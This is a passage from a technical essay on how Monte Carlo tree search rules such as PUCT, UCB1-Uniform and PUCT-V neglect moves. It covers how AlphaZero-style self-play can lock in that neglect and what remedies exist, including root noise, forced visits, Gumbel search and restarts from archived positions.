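The correction has no effect until the search reaches the end of a game somewhere in the tree. In the opening and middle of a Go game, σ stays at 1 for every move, so MCTS-T is identical to the standard algorithm. Moerland and colleagues acknowledge that the correction could reduce exploration of a poor subtree that contains a rare reward. Their test does not show how it would behave on the D-chain, where the exits give high rewards. MCTS-T would remove the exploration bonus from an exit that ends the game, but the search could still return to that exit because its average would stay high.

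### Searching for extreme values

*Extreme Value Monte Carlo Tree Search for Classical Planning* (Asai and Wissow, 2026) argues that how a search picks branches should match how it backs up values. In classical planning, a program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, guided by a heuristic that estimates the remaining cost. One good sequence is enough, so the lowest cost in a branch matters more than the average. The average can even become meaningless. If three positions have estimated costs of 3, 5 and 4 and a fourth is a dead end with infinite cost, the branch's average is infinite.

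Earlier planners had backed up the minimum but kept UCB1, whose bonus is meant for averages. Asai and Wissow turned to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest or smallest values in a sample. They model the heuristic values in a branch as uniformly distributed between unknown limits, which they estimate by the lowest value l and the highest value u found so far. Their rule, UCB1-Uniform, picks the branch with the lowest score:

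$$\text{score}_i = \frac{u_i + l_i}{2} - (u_i - l_i)\sqrt{6\,n_i \ln t}.$$

The second term grows with the branch's own visits, unlike UCB1's bonus. If two branches both contain costs between 4 and 6, and one has four visits and the other has two, UCB1-Uniform continues with the one that has four. This helps the search cross a plateau, a region where the heuristic gives little guidance, instead of spreading its effort over several plateaus. A branch whose values are all equal gets no bonus. The rule therefore does not make up for neglect and can increase it.

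Asai and Wissow tested the rules on 772 problems from 24 planning domains, with a limit of 10,000 evaluated positions per problem. The table shows the average number of problems solved over five runs with FF, a standard heuristic.

| Selection rule | Average backup | Minimum or maximum backup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UCB1 | 412 | 459.4 |
| UCB1-Normal2, which assumes normally distributed values | 583.0 | 567.2 |
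| UCB1-Uniform | not applicable | 606.4 |

Greedy best-first search, which always expands the position with the lowest estimated cost, solved 538 problems. Replacing the average helped UCB1 but hurt the rule designed for normal distributions, so the best backup depends on the selection rule. Aiming for the single best reward was not enough by itself, since three existing bandit rules that do this solved only 162 to 268 problems.

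In a second test, which used problems from a 2018 planning competition and a five-minute limit, UCB1-Uniform solved 80.0 problems on average, against 81.6 for UCB1-Normal2. It had the best score on the competition's measure, which rewards speed, at 53.2 against 48.6. Results varied widely by domain. UCB1-Uniform solved 19 problems in the snake domain, where greedy search solved 5, but it solved only 5 in termes, where greedy search solved 12.

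These planners succeed if they find any line that reaches the goal, and they can check whether it does. A game program rarely has such a check, and its best-looking line may depend on an evaluation error or on a reply that the opponent will not choose. UCB1-Uniform also has a weaker guarantee than UCB1, since in the worst case its regret bound grows polynomially instead of logarithmically.

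## How AlphaZero-style search neglects moves

PUCT explores a move in proportion to a neural network's first impression of it. The full score of move i is

$$\text{score}_i = Q_i + c\,P_i\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_i}.$$

Here Qᵢ is the move's average value so far, Pᵢ is its prior, and N and nᵢ are the numbers of visits to the parent position and to the move. Values in this section run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, so if there are no draws, a gap of 0.3 is a difference of 15 percentage points in the chance of winning. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) uses the rule with c = 1.5 in a chess program trained for two and a half days on one eight-GPU machine. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) uses c = 1.1 in the Go program KataGo.

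AlphaZero-style search replaces UCT's random playout with the network's estimate of a new position. This removes the randomness of playouts, but the network's estimate can still be wrong. Unlike UCT, the search also does not have to try every move. UCB1's bonus is infinite for an unvisited move, while the 1 in PUCT's denominator keeps the bonus finite, so the search may never visit a move with a low prior.

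### Waiting for a first visit

Suppose that the search values an untried move at g below the leader. The leader has so many visits that its own bonus is negligible. The untried move then gets its first visit when

$$c\,P\sqrt{N} \ge g \quad\text{and so}\quad N \ge \left(\frac{g}{cP}\right)^2.$$

With c = 1.5 and a gap of 0.3, the search first tries a move with a prior of 0.001 after about 40,000 visits to the parent, and a move with a prior of 0.0001 after about 4 million. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per search in training. In a search of that size, a move this far behind gets no visits if its prior is below about 0.8%.

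One visit may not be enough, and a move with n visits doesn't get another until N reaches ((n+1)g/cP)². The last column of the table assumes that the network's first evaluation puts the move 0.6 behind the leader.

| Prior | First visit | Second visit, after a poor evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 400 | 6,400 |
| 0.001 | 40,000 | 640,000 |
| 0.0001 | 4 million | 64 million |

The leader's bonus, left out here, makes the 400 somewhat longer and hardly affects the rest.

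The number of parent visits needed before the search tries a move again grows with the square of the number of poor results, whereas under UCT it grows exponentially. A move with a prior of 0.1 that has trailed by 0.6 through ten visits gets its eleventh at around 2,000 parent visits. Under UCT with c = 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1, where the same gap is 0.3, the eleventh visit would come at about six billion parent visits.

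The next table compares how many visits a move receives if its value stays 0.3 below the leading move's throughout the search. The leading move has a prior of 0.7, and the UCT constants are again those for rewards between 0 and 1.

| Rule | 800 simulations | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCT, c = √2 | 155 | 489 | 1,146 |
| UCT, c = 0.2 | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| PUCT, prior 0.2 | 25 | 96 | 996 |
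| PUCT, prior 0.05 | 6 | 24 | 249 |
| PUCT, prior 0.01 | 1 | 4 | 49 |
| PUCT, prior 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The number of visits to a low-reward move grows with the square root of the total number of simulations under PUCT, but only with its logarithm under UCT. Whether PUCT neglects a move more than UCT with c = 0.2 therefore depends on the simulation budget as well as the move's prior. To get as many visits as under UCT, the move needs a prior of about 7% at 800 simulations, about 3% at 10,000, and about 0.5% at a million.

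PUCT's square root has no derivation. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Weichart, 2025) describes PUCT as an empirical design and compares it with a more principled rule that puts the prior inside UCB1's bonus, giving c√(P ln N/(1+n)). That rule would be far worse for unlikely moves. With the same constant and gap, a move with a prior of 0.01 gets its first visit after about 55 parent visits, but a move with a prior of 0.001 gets its first visit only after about 10¹⁷.

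*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) later offered a justification for AlphaZero's search by showing that its visit counts approximately maximise the average value minus a penalty for departing from the network's priors. The penalty weakens as the search goes on. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that the exact solution to this maximisation is the one that makes all the PUCT scores equal, and plots the scores of an ordinary search approaching each other over time. The exact solution gives every move a positive share of the visits, but for a move with a prior of 0.001 in a search of 800 visits, that share is about an eighth of a visit, and the search can only make whole visits.

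When all moves have the same value, the search visits them roughly in proportion to their priors, as Wu notes, because those visit counts make the scores equal. So until the search finds differences in value, its visits follow the network's priors.

### Signs of the problem in real programs

The developers of Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) reported a symptom that fits this arithmetic. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, and in long searches it usually stuck to one move and never switched. They suspected the constant c. DeepMind's pseudocode, published that month, showed that AlphaZero's c grows with the number of visits. On the scale used here, and with Leela's adjustment for that scale, it is

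$$c = 2.5 + 2\ln\frac{N + 19{,}653}{19{,}652},$$

or about 2.6 at 800 visits and 10.4 at a million. The growth makes little difference to a short search. In a long one it matters a lot: with a gap of 0.3, a move with a prior of 0.0001 gets its first visit at about 178,000 parent visits instead of the 1.44 million it would need if c stayed at 2.5.

In informal tests of KataGo, Wu saw that a good but surprising move might get a negative first evaluation, and the search then did not find it. Czech, Korus and Kersting, in *Improving AlphaZero Using Monte-Carlo Graph Search*, say that PUCT often needs an "unpractical amount of simulations" to return to the best move after misleading first visits. Neither source reports how often this happens. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* also lists overlooked runner-up moves among the inefficiencies of self-play.

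Braun reports that at 600 visits, the chess program picked the same move as it did at 10,000 visits in only 72.4% of positions. Neglect doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since some of the other 27.6% must be close calls where either move would do. Still, more visits clearly helped. Against a fixed opponent, the same network scored 0.318 with 200 visits per move and 0.748 with 1,600.

Some engines also deliberately stop searching certain moves. These engines play the move with the most visits, so a move too far behind to catch up can no longer be chosen. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* describes a setting, on by default, that stops the search from visiting such moves. For example, if the leading move has 5,000 visits, its rival has 2,500 and only 2,000 visits remain, the engine stops searching the rival, even if the rival's average has just overtaken the leader's.

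### What to assume about an untried move

All of these waits depend on the gap in value between the leading move and a move the search has not yet evaluated. The search has to assume a value for the unevaluated move, and programmers call this assumed value first-play urgency.

Sources disagree about what value AlphaZero assumed for unvisited moves. Its code returns 0 for a move with no visits, which puct9, in *What the FPU?*, and Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* both interpret as a draw on a scale from −1 to +1. But Leela Chess Zero's 2018 post found that AlphaZero's values run from 0 to 1, so 0 is a loss. Czech and colleagues also treat unvisited moves as losses. The post's reading looks right because it establishes the scale before interpreting the 0.

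KataGo starts from the value of the parent position instead and subtracts

$$0.2\sqrt{P_{\text{explored}}},$$

where P_explored is the sum of the priors of the moves already tried. Once those moves hold 81% of the prior, an untried move counts as 0.18 worse than its parent. At the root, KataGo drops the reduction when it adds random noise to the priors for training. Leela Chess Zero likewise subtracts an amount that depends on the priors already visited, on the reasoning that the moves left over are the ones the network liked least.

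The choice matters most when one side is ahead. The table shows how many visits the parent needs before a move with a prior of 0.001 gets its first visit, assuming c = 1.5 and a parent value equal to the leader's.

| Value assumed for an untried move | Leader at −0.5 | Leader at +0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss (−1) | about 111,000 | 1 million |
| Draw (0) | within a few visits, after likelier untried moves | about 111,000 |
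| Parent's value minus 0.2 | about 18,000 | about 18,000 |

If every unvisited move is given the same fixed placeholder value, the search keeps to moves it has already tried when it is winning and tries more new ones when it is losing. This difference comes from the placeholder value, though an observer could easily mistake it for an attitude to risk.

puct9 ran into the losing side of this in a five-in-a-row program that assumed a draw. Whenever the player to move was worse off, hundreds of moves received a visit or so each, and over 200 playouts out of a budget of 400 to 800 could go to moves the network had dismissed. In about 100,000 self-play positions, the value that a move turned out to have was on average close to 0.7V + 0.4P − 0.2, where V is the network's value for the position. For an unlikely move this is 0.2 below an even position, which happens to match KataGo's figure, but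 0.35 below when V is +0.5 and only 0.05 below when V is −0.5. As puct9 concedes, a better guess does not have to make a better search, because it may reduce exploration.

Developers tune the number. Leela Chess Zero's *Upgrading to Lc0 v0.21.1 in CuteChess* (2019) gives a default of 1.2, up from −1.0 because the meaning of the setting had changed, and the current default is a reduction of 0.33. Leela Chess Zero also flattens the priors. If the network rates a move a thousand times less likely than the favourite, the default "temperature" of 1.36 makes it only about 160 times less likely, so the search can first visit that move many times sooner. KataGo's version 1.11 notes describe a newer method that gives preference to entirely new moves when the known ones have turned out worse than expected.

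### Results that depend on order

PUCT makes the same choice every time it searches a position from scratch if it runs on one processor thread with a fixed network and no added noise, though real engines rarely meet all these conditions.

A graphics processor evaluates many positions at once, so the engine has to pick several leaves before any of them has been evaluated. To keep these picks from all following the same path, many programs apply a virtual loss, which counts each simulation as lost until its evaluation arrives. If the leading move has an average of 0.3 from 50 visits and 16 simulations are waiting below it, its average temporarily falls to about −0.02, and other moves get visits they would not get in a sequential search. If the same average comes from 1,000 visits, it falls only to 0.28. Leela Chess Zero adds the waiting visits to the count but doesn't change the average, which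 leads to more sensible choices of position but sends more simulations down the same path.

Braun measured the drop in playing strength in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. At 1,000 searches per move, evaluating 16 leaves in parallel lowered the rating by 45 points, which is less than the uncertainty in the match results. At 100 searches, it lowered the rating by about 235. This agrees with the arithmetic above, since a short search has too few real results to outweigh the virtual losses. Virtual losses can crudely relieve neglect by pushing visits onto siblings, but timing determines which siblings get them, regardless of which are worth re-examining. If evaluations come back in a different order on the next run, the visits can go elsewhere.

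Tree reuse makes the search depend on the game so far, because an engine inherits fewer visits after a reply it did not expect. The inherited visits help untried moves a little, since they count towards N, but they also preserve low averages from the previous search. Braun's program keeps 60% of the subtree's visits after each move. If it reduces every move's visits by the same proportion, the bonus of a move with many visits rises by about 29%, because the bonus grows with the square root of N but is divided by roughly the move's own visit count. The search then returns sooner to moves with low averages.

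In the graph search of Czech and colleagues, all routes to a position share one node, but each parent keeps its own estimate of the move leading there. The search updates that estimate only when it next goes through that parent. A neglected move can therefore keep its old low value even after the search has explored the resulting position at length by another route. When a simulation returns to the move and finds that its value differs from the position's by more than 0.01, it passes a correction up the tree without running the network again.

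How much sharing happens is disputed. Czech and colleagues gained about 110 Elo from graph search in crazyhouse, a chess variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. The KataGo notes report gains from zero to nearly 100 Elo, depending on hardware and thinking time. In Braun's chess tests, sharing avoided less than 0.2% of network evaluations, and the search ran about 8% slower. But Braun tested an untrained network and merged only positions that matched in every detail, including move counters. Braun also used at most 10,000 searches, while the crazyhouse trees had 100,000 to 800,000 nodes.

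### Remedies and their measured effect

The graph-search paper also tested the most direct remedy, visiting neglected moves at random. With a small probability ε, a simulation follows the best line known so far to a random, usually shallow, depth and tries an unexplored move there. This gives the move a real value but leaves the averages above it unchanged, so a bad random move doesn't lower its parents' values. In crazyhouse at five seconds per move, this change alone raised the engine CrazyAra's rating by about 100 Elo. The gains were much smaller in chess, where all the paper's changes together added about 69 Elo.

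That is the best evidence here that neglect makes an AlphaZero-style engine lose games, because the change does little except make the search visit moves that PUCT would have neglected. It doesn't show whether neglect makes the engine more or less cautious, since the neglected moves might just as well have been quiet defences as wild attacks.

Czech and colleagues also changed how the program chooses which move to play after the search. If the move with the second-most visits has a higher average value than the leader, they increase its share of the visits by twice the difference in averages times the leader's share. For example, suppose the leader has 60% of the visits and the runner-up has 30%, but the runner-up's average is 0.3 higher. The runner-up gains 36 percentage points and overtakes the leader with 66%. This helps a good move whose visit count has not caught up yet, but not a move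 with no visits.

Weichart's variance-aware rule, PUCT-V, gives more exploration to moves whose results vary:

$$\text{score}_i = Q_i + \sqrt{2}\,P_i\,\hat\sigma_i\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_i} + 3\,P_i\,\frac{\ln N}{1+n_i},$$

where σ̂ᵢ is the standard deviation of the results from the move so far. This looks like the natural cure for the hot stove effect, since the noisier of two moves needs more samples and now gets them.

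PUCT-V mostly outperformed PUCT in Weichart's tests. On two-armed bandits with 400,000 pulls, it had lower regret with or without a useful prior, most clearly when the arms had similar average rewards. On artificial trees with 1,000 simulations, its advantage grew with depth and with the number of moves. Weichart then trained agents on small versions of Atari games, with 64 simulations per move. PUCT-V did better than PUCT on Asterix and Seaquest, which involve randomness, and about the same on the deterministic games. The Atari scores come from the trained network playing without search, so they measure what the network learned from the searches rather than how well the searches chose moves.

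However, when a move has only one visit, the standard deviation of its results is 0. Weichart's update formula records that value, so the square-root term vanishes and only the logarithm is left. If such a move trails by 0.3, it gets its second visit when N reaches exp(0.2/P). With a prior of 0.05, that takes 55 parent visits, close to the 64 under PUCT with c = 1.5. With a prior of 0.01, it takes about 485 million, compared with 1,600 under PUCT. Taken literally, the rule helps moves whose results have already varied, but it can lead the search to abandon an unlikely move after one bad evaluation.

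In a bachelor's thesis, *Utilizing Variance and Uncertainty in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Růžička (2023) tried a related idea in CrazyAra. The idea had worked in KataGo, but it made CrazyAra weaker at chess and crazyhouse. So it is not clear that variance-based exploration helps strong game programs in general.

### Tree search with language models

Developers have also applied these rules to language models, where a branch is a reasoning step or a choice of how to approach a task. The measurements so far are mixed.

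*Tree-Structured Synergy of Large Language Models and Bayesian Optimization for Efficient CASH* (2026) uses a language model to help choose machine-learning methods and their settings. Across 10 datasets, PUCT had the best average rank of four selection rules (1.65), followed by Thompson sampling (2.50), UCT (2.90) and epsilon-greedy (2.95). This doesn't conflict with the crazyhouse result, which came from adding epsilon-greedy to PUCT rather than replacing PUCT with it.

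*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports excessive exploration, the opposite of neglect. On one mathematics problem, an AlphaZero-style search kept backtracking and repeating itself, and it left lines of reasoning with estimated values as high as 1.0. The paper attributes this to the exploration bonus but does not test that explanation by varying the settings, because each tree could cost about $100 to build.

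Both faults may arise because visit counts are less informative in text than on a board. According to *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026), two branches may state the same strategy in different words, and the search then counts the second as unexplored even after exploring the first. Visits to paraphrases leave fewer for different strategies. The paper replaces the counts with learned estimates, shared between similar branches, of how familiar a line of reasoning is. It reports better results than strong tree-search baselines on mathematics with tools and on search tasks. None of the three papers measures whether the search prefers safe answers.

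### Are these programs cautious?

The training of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, counted a win as +1 and a loss as −1, whatever the margin. A program with that goal plays a move that wins 95% of the time by half a point over one that wins 90% of the time by 20 points. It would do so even if it had unlimited search and neglected no moves. This could explain AlphaGo's reputation for playing safe and narrow wins such as its half-point victory in May 2017 over Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

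In a game without draws, risk aversion about the result can't affect the choice of move, because two moves with the same chance of winning have the same spread of outcomes. In chess, a certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing are both worth 0, but their spreads differ.

PUCT may favour a safe draw over a risky move with the same expected result. Suppose that both moves have a prior of 0.5, the safe one always returns 0, and each visit to the risky one returns +1 or −1 with equal probability. UCB1 with its theoretical constant is nearly neutral between them, because its bonus slowly grows relative to the random error in the risky move's average. PUCT's bonus shrinks at the same rate as that error. After N visits split evenly, the bonus with c = 1.5 is about 1.5/√N and the typical error is about 1.4/√N.

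If x is the risky move's share of the visits, equal scores require its total winnings to be

$$cP\sqrt{N}\left(\frac{1}{1-x} - 2\right).$$

The winnings average zero over many searches, so 1/(1−x) must average 2. Since 1/(1−x) equals 2 when x is a half and rises more and more steeply with x, x must average less than a half. If we treat the winnings as a continuous random walk, the risky move gets about 42% of the visits on average, and it gets the most visits in about 38% of searches. A longer search does not change these figures unless c grows.

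PUCT can therefore be risk-averse, for a reason that largely doesn't apply to UCB1. The effect is much smaller under realistic conditions. With AlphaZero's starting value of 2.5 for c, the share is about 46%. If results vary by 0.2 instead of 1, as they might when a network scores similar positions, the share is within half a percentage point of 50% even with c = 1.5. A network's errors also aren't independent from one visit to the next, so they won't average out as the calculation assumes.

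The priors have a much stronger influence. If the risky move has a prior of 0.3 and the safe one 0.01, the search neglects the safe move. PUCT is conservative in that it stays close to the network's initial move preferences, but those may favour risky moves. Some of Leela's users have complained that it takes too many risks. In *Idea*, a post on the engine's forum, Hadzic (2021) proposed that it should consider the range of a move's possible values, so that it could prefer a steady 0.15 to an unpredictable 0.2. Someone objected that the expected value already includes the penalty for bad outcomes. Warren Smith, who had worked on game search in the 1990s, answered that knowing the spread is still useful for deciding where to search deeper, which is how PUCT-V uses it.

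To isolate the effect of neglect, an experimenter could build positions with two moves of equal true value, one steady and one variable, and run two searches with the same network, priors and budget. One search would use ordinary PUCT, and the other would divide its root visits equally between the moves. Both would pick the move with the higher average value, since equal visit counts can't rank the moves in the second search. Swapping the two priors halfway through the experiment would cancel the network's preference, and each run would need fresh evaluation errors that stay fixed throughout the search. Any difference in how often the two searches chose the steady move would then come from how they allocated visits. A few hundred runs of each should be enough to detect a difference as large as that between 38% and 50%.

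None of the experiments in this section has that design. Weichart measured regret and game scores, while Braun and Czech and colleagues measured playing strength. All of these can improve without any change in the preference for steady moves. Haupt and Narayanan's simulations come closest, but they used bandits, without a tree or priors.

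## How self-play training can lock in a neglected move

The priors that steer an AlphaZero search come from earlier searches. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, describe the training loop. On every turn of a game against itself, the program runs a search and converts the visit counts into shares, so a move with 200 of 800 visits has a share of 25%. It later adjusts the network to reduce

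$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_i \pi_i \ln p_i$$

for each position, plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's prediction of it, πᵢ is the visit share of move i, and pᵢ is the network's probability for that move. The squared term improves the value estimates, and the sum pulls the probabilities towards the visit shares. The new network then supplies the priors and evaluations for the next games.

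When AlphaZero's search gives a move more visits than its prior suggested, the network learns to prefer that move, and the next search starts from a better guess. AlphaZero improves this way, but the same training also teaches the network to give low priors to moves the search neglected, so later searches tend to neglect them too.

If a move has a prior of 0.5% and seems 0.3 worse than the leader, PUCT with c = 1.5 would first visit it after about 1,600 simulations. A search of 800 simulations gives it no visits, so training lowers its prior and raises those of the visited moves. If its prior halves to 0.25%, the first visit would take about 6,400 simulations, because halving the prior quadruples the number required. After five halvings in total, the prior is about 0.016% and the first visit would take about 1.6 million simulations.

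The decline slows as the prior shrinks, because each training step lowers the network's raw output for an unvisited move by an amount proportional to the move's current probability. If nothing else changed, each halving of the prior would take about twice as much training as the one before, and the prior would never reach zero. Learning from similar positions can also raise the prior again.

Even a move that starts with a high prior can drop out of the search. The table assumes that the move stays 0.3 behind the leading move and that the network matches the visit shares exactly after each cycle.

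| Cycle | Prior | Visits out of 800 | Next prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 25 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 3 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0 | 0 |

Nothing is lost if the move really is bad, but if the gap of 0.3 is a mistake, the loop also removes the data that would correct it. This is the hot stove effect again, now over a whole training run. Because the program stops playing the move, the positions that follow it stop appearing in its games, and the value estimates for those positions improve only through what the network learns from other positions.

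An engine can also misjudge a move that its search hasn't neglected, because its network is inaccurate. One test is to force several hundred visits onto the move while keeping the network fixed. If the move's estimate rises above the leader's, the search had neglected it. If the estimate stays low, the network needs better training data.

### Random noise at the root

AlphaZero's main countermeasure is to mix random noise into the priors of the moves at the root:

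$$P_i = 0.75\,p_i + 0.25\,\eta_i$$

The ηᵢ are random shares that add up to 1, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. A small α concentrates the noise on a few moves. AlphaZero used 0.03 for Go and 0.3 for chess, which has far fewer legal moves.

Suppose a move's own prior is negligible and the move seems 0.3 behind before its first visit. As calculated earlier, a first visit within 800 simulations then requires a prior of about 0.8%, or 3.2% of the noise. If the network's first evaluation then puts the move 0.6 behind, a second visit requires a prior of about 3%, or 12% of the noise. The Dirichlet distribution determines how often a particular move receives shares this large.

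| | Go, 361 moves | Chess, 30 moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one visit | 2.5% of searches | 29% of searches |
| At least two visits, after a poor evaluation | 0.4% | 8% |

In Go, noise therefore causes about one search in 40 to visit the move, usually only once. That may be enough in an opening position that recurs in thousands of games, but a position from the middle of a game may never occur again.

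Noise also works badly for a move that is good only because of a surprising follow-up, because AlphaZero adds noise only at the root. The noise has to favor the move, the program has to play it, and the noise has to favor the follow-up on a later turn. If the move got one of 800 visits and the program chose moves in proportion to visits, it would play that move once in 800 tries on average. With the Go figures, the probability of the whole sequence is less than one in a million.

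More noise would help, but the network would then learn from weaker play. When Trudeau and Bowling tuned AlphaZero for 9×9 Go, the best noise weight was 0.1 instead of 0.25.

### Sampling moves and forcing visits

AlphaZero also varies its games by sampling early moves instead of always playing the most visited one. It chooses each move with probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count and τ is a temperature. At a temperature of 1, a move with 3 of 800 visits has a 0.4% chance of being played. A move with no visits is never played, whatever the temperature.

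The sampling also stops early. According to Leela Chess Zero's 2018 post, AlphaZero's pseudocode applies it only to the first 15 moves, although the published paper describes it for the whole game. In Trudeau and Bowling's Connect Four experiments, AlphaZero sampled the first ten moves, and the curve of distinct positions reached at each depth bent sharply downward at move ten. The drawback of sampling for longer is that the value network learns from games with more random blunders. Leela's developers hoped the 15-move limit would stop their engine from overrating drawn positions in anticipation of a blunder by the opponent.

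KataGo deals more directly with the problem that a good move may look bad on its first visit. Wu guarantees every root move that has received at least one visit a minimum of

$$n_{\text{forced}} = \sqrt{2\,P\,N}$$

visits, where P includes the noise. With a prior of 3% and 800 simulations, the minimum is seven. Ordinary PUCT with KataGo's constant would give the move only one if it trailed by 0.6.

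Most such moves are bad, and training on the extra visits would teach the network to play them. Before training, KataGo therefore subtracts the forced visits that PUCT would not have chosen, and it drops any move left with a single visit. If the move in the example still trails by 0.6 after seven visits, its training target is 0. If the move turns out to be good, its visits stay in the target.

Without forced visits and this pruning, KataGo needed about 25% more training to reach the same strength. After about two days, with equal compute, its rating was 53 Elo lower. The two techniques made little difference early in the run and more later. Trudeau and Bowling also found that adding both techniques to their own method sped up learning in Connect Four. But both tests combined forced visits with pruning, so the gain might come mainly from the pruning.

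Forced visits cannot help a move that never gets its first visit, or one that still looks bad after seven visits. In the second case, pruning removes the move's visits from the training data, whereas AlphaZero would have kept the few that noise produced.

### When too few visits make the network worse

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) shows that training on visit counts can weaken a network even when every evaluation is correct. In its example, three moves are worth 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Choosing at random by these probabilities gives an average reward of 0.2. A search that tries only the two most likely moves picks one of them and gets 0.

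PUCT without noise does the same with two simulations, and doesn't try the good move until the fourth. After two simulations, the visit shares are 50%, 50% and 0%. A network that learned these shares would never play the good move, and its average would fall from 0.2 to 0.

Danihelka and colleagues' repair starts by choosing which moves to search at random. It adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each move's probability and keeps the moves with the highest sums, usually 16 of them. This is equivalent to drawing moves according to the network's probabilities without drawing any move twice. Sequential halving then divides the simulations among them and compares them by

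$$g_i + \ln p_i + (50 + N_{\max})\,Q_i,$$

where gᵢ is the same random number as before, Nₘₐₓ is the highest visit count, and Qᵢ is the move's average value on a scale from 0 to 1.

The candidates always include the move with the highest gᵢ + ln pᵢ, which is the move the network would have played by drawing at random. Another move can overtake it only if it has a higher value, so if the values are correct, the search does at least as well on average as the network alone. In the three-move example with two simulations, the good move is among the candidates 49% of the time, so the average rises from 0.2 to about 0.49.

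The training target also changes. An unvisited move gets an assumed value instead of a share of zero. This value blends the network's evaluation of the position with the results of the visited moves. If the search tries the two worthless moves in the example, the third move's target becomes about 88%, assuming the network correctly values the position at 0.2.

In 2022, Danihelka and colleagues tested the method mainly on MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns a model of the game instead of using its rules. On 9×9 Go, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with four or fewer simulations, while the Gumbel version needed two. With 400 simulations, the Gumbel versions matched or slightly exceeded the ordinary versions on 19×19 Go and chess.

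The results with few simulations are good evidence that neglect can stop learning altogether, because the Gumbel method changes which moves the search tries and what the network learns from them. The results with 400 simulations suggest that neglect does much less damage at AlphaZero's usual budgets. Danihelka and colleagues also write that AlphaZero works well with many simulations. Later training experiments, including those by Trudeau and Bowling, kept AlphaZero's ordinary search, so they do not test the Gumbel method.

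The new target also does little to preserve an unvisited move's probability in a long search. With 800 simulations and 16 candidates, the winner gets about 187 visits. If its value is 0.05 above the assumed value of an unvisited move, the formula lowers the unvisited move's probability relative to the winner's by a factor of about 140,000. But random selection tests unlikely moves better than noise does. If one move holds 90% of the probability and 360 others share the rest equally, each of the others becomes a candidate in about 4% of searches and then gets 12 visits before the first cut.

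### Starting games somewhere else

All of these methods still start every game from the opening position. KataGo makes some exceptions to reach positions that its normal play would avoid. In 2.5% of positions, it branches off to an alternative move, usually one drawn according to the network's probabilities. One branch in 20 uses a legal move chosen completely at random, so on a full-size Go board a given unlikely move is picked this way about once in 290,000 positions. In 5% of games, KataGo also evaluates between three and ten random moves early on and plays the best. Wu expected these measures to affect strength only slightly, and used them mainly to make the program better at analysing human games.

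Trudeau and Bowling's Go-Exploit goes much further. It archives earlier positions and starts many of its games from one chosen at random. Some versions archive positions from actual games, and others archive positions from searches, including lines that the program never played. After a third of the training on 9×9 Go, the four versions scored between 75% and 80% against AlphaZero. By the end of training, their scores had fallen to between 64% and 67%. In Connect Four, they scored between 59% and 64% at the end.

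Go-Exploit's value estimates were also more accurate. On positions from searches in 9×9 Go, its mean squared error was between 0.165 and 0.179, compared with 0.244 for AlphaZero. But games that start partway through are shorter, so Go-Exploit finished about twice as many games for the same amount of training, and each game provides an independent result to learn from. The improvement may come as much from these extra results as from revisiting neglected lines.

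If neglected lines were the main problem, archiving positions from searches should help more than archiving positions from games. It did in Connect Four, especially early in training. But in 9×9 Go, the search-based version scored only 40% against the game-based version after a third of the training and 47% at the end. AlphaZero also eventually played about as well as Go-Exploit against a fixed opponent in 9×9 Go, so the restarts mostly saved time rather than fixing a weakness that AlphaZero would never have overcome.

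*Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that random restarts become less useful as training goes on, because the network has already mastered most of the archived positions. Its program starts about half of its games from archived positions, favouring those where the search's evaluations from that point to the end of the game differed most from the result. Across 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex, it finished on average 77 Elo above AlphaZero and 89 above Go-Exploit. Go-Exploit was therefore rated slightly below AlphaZero, but it did better than AlphaZero against established programs in all three games.

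Tsai and colleagues then trained a strong 9×9 Go network, which had won 69.3% of its games against KataGo, for another 40 rounds. Its win rate was 70.2% after ordinary self-play and 69.2% after Go-Exploit, both changes well within the margin of error. After training that restarted from badly judged positions, it was 78.2%. Some mistakes had evidently survived because the network rarely had a chance to correct them during ordinary self-play.

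Of these experiments, this one comes closest to demonstrating lock-in, but it doesn't show that the search had neglected a good move. A position can get on the list just because it was evaluated wrongly, and the remedy was new training data. The average error of the selected Go positions fell from 0.655 to 0.296 while they were on the list, but part of the drop would have happened anyway, because a position selected after one surprising result will usually produce a less surprising one next time.

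*Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training*, a 2025 paper by Cheng and three co-authors, addresses overlooked moves more directly. Their program branches off from positions where the predicted winner is likely to change, and plays moves that the search nearly chose. It then combines the branches' results into a less noisy value target. The paper reports that this improved sample efficiency by 58.5% early in training on 9×9 Go and by 47.3% late in training on 19×19 Go, and that ten variations per game worked best. As with Go-Exploit, better value targets could explain part of the gain.

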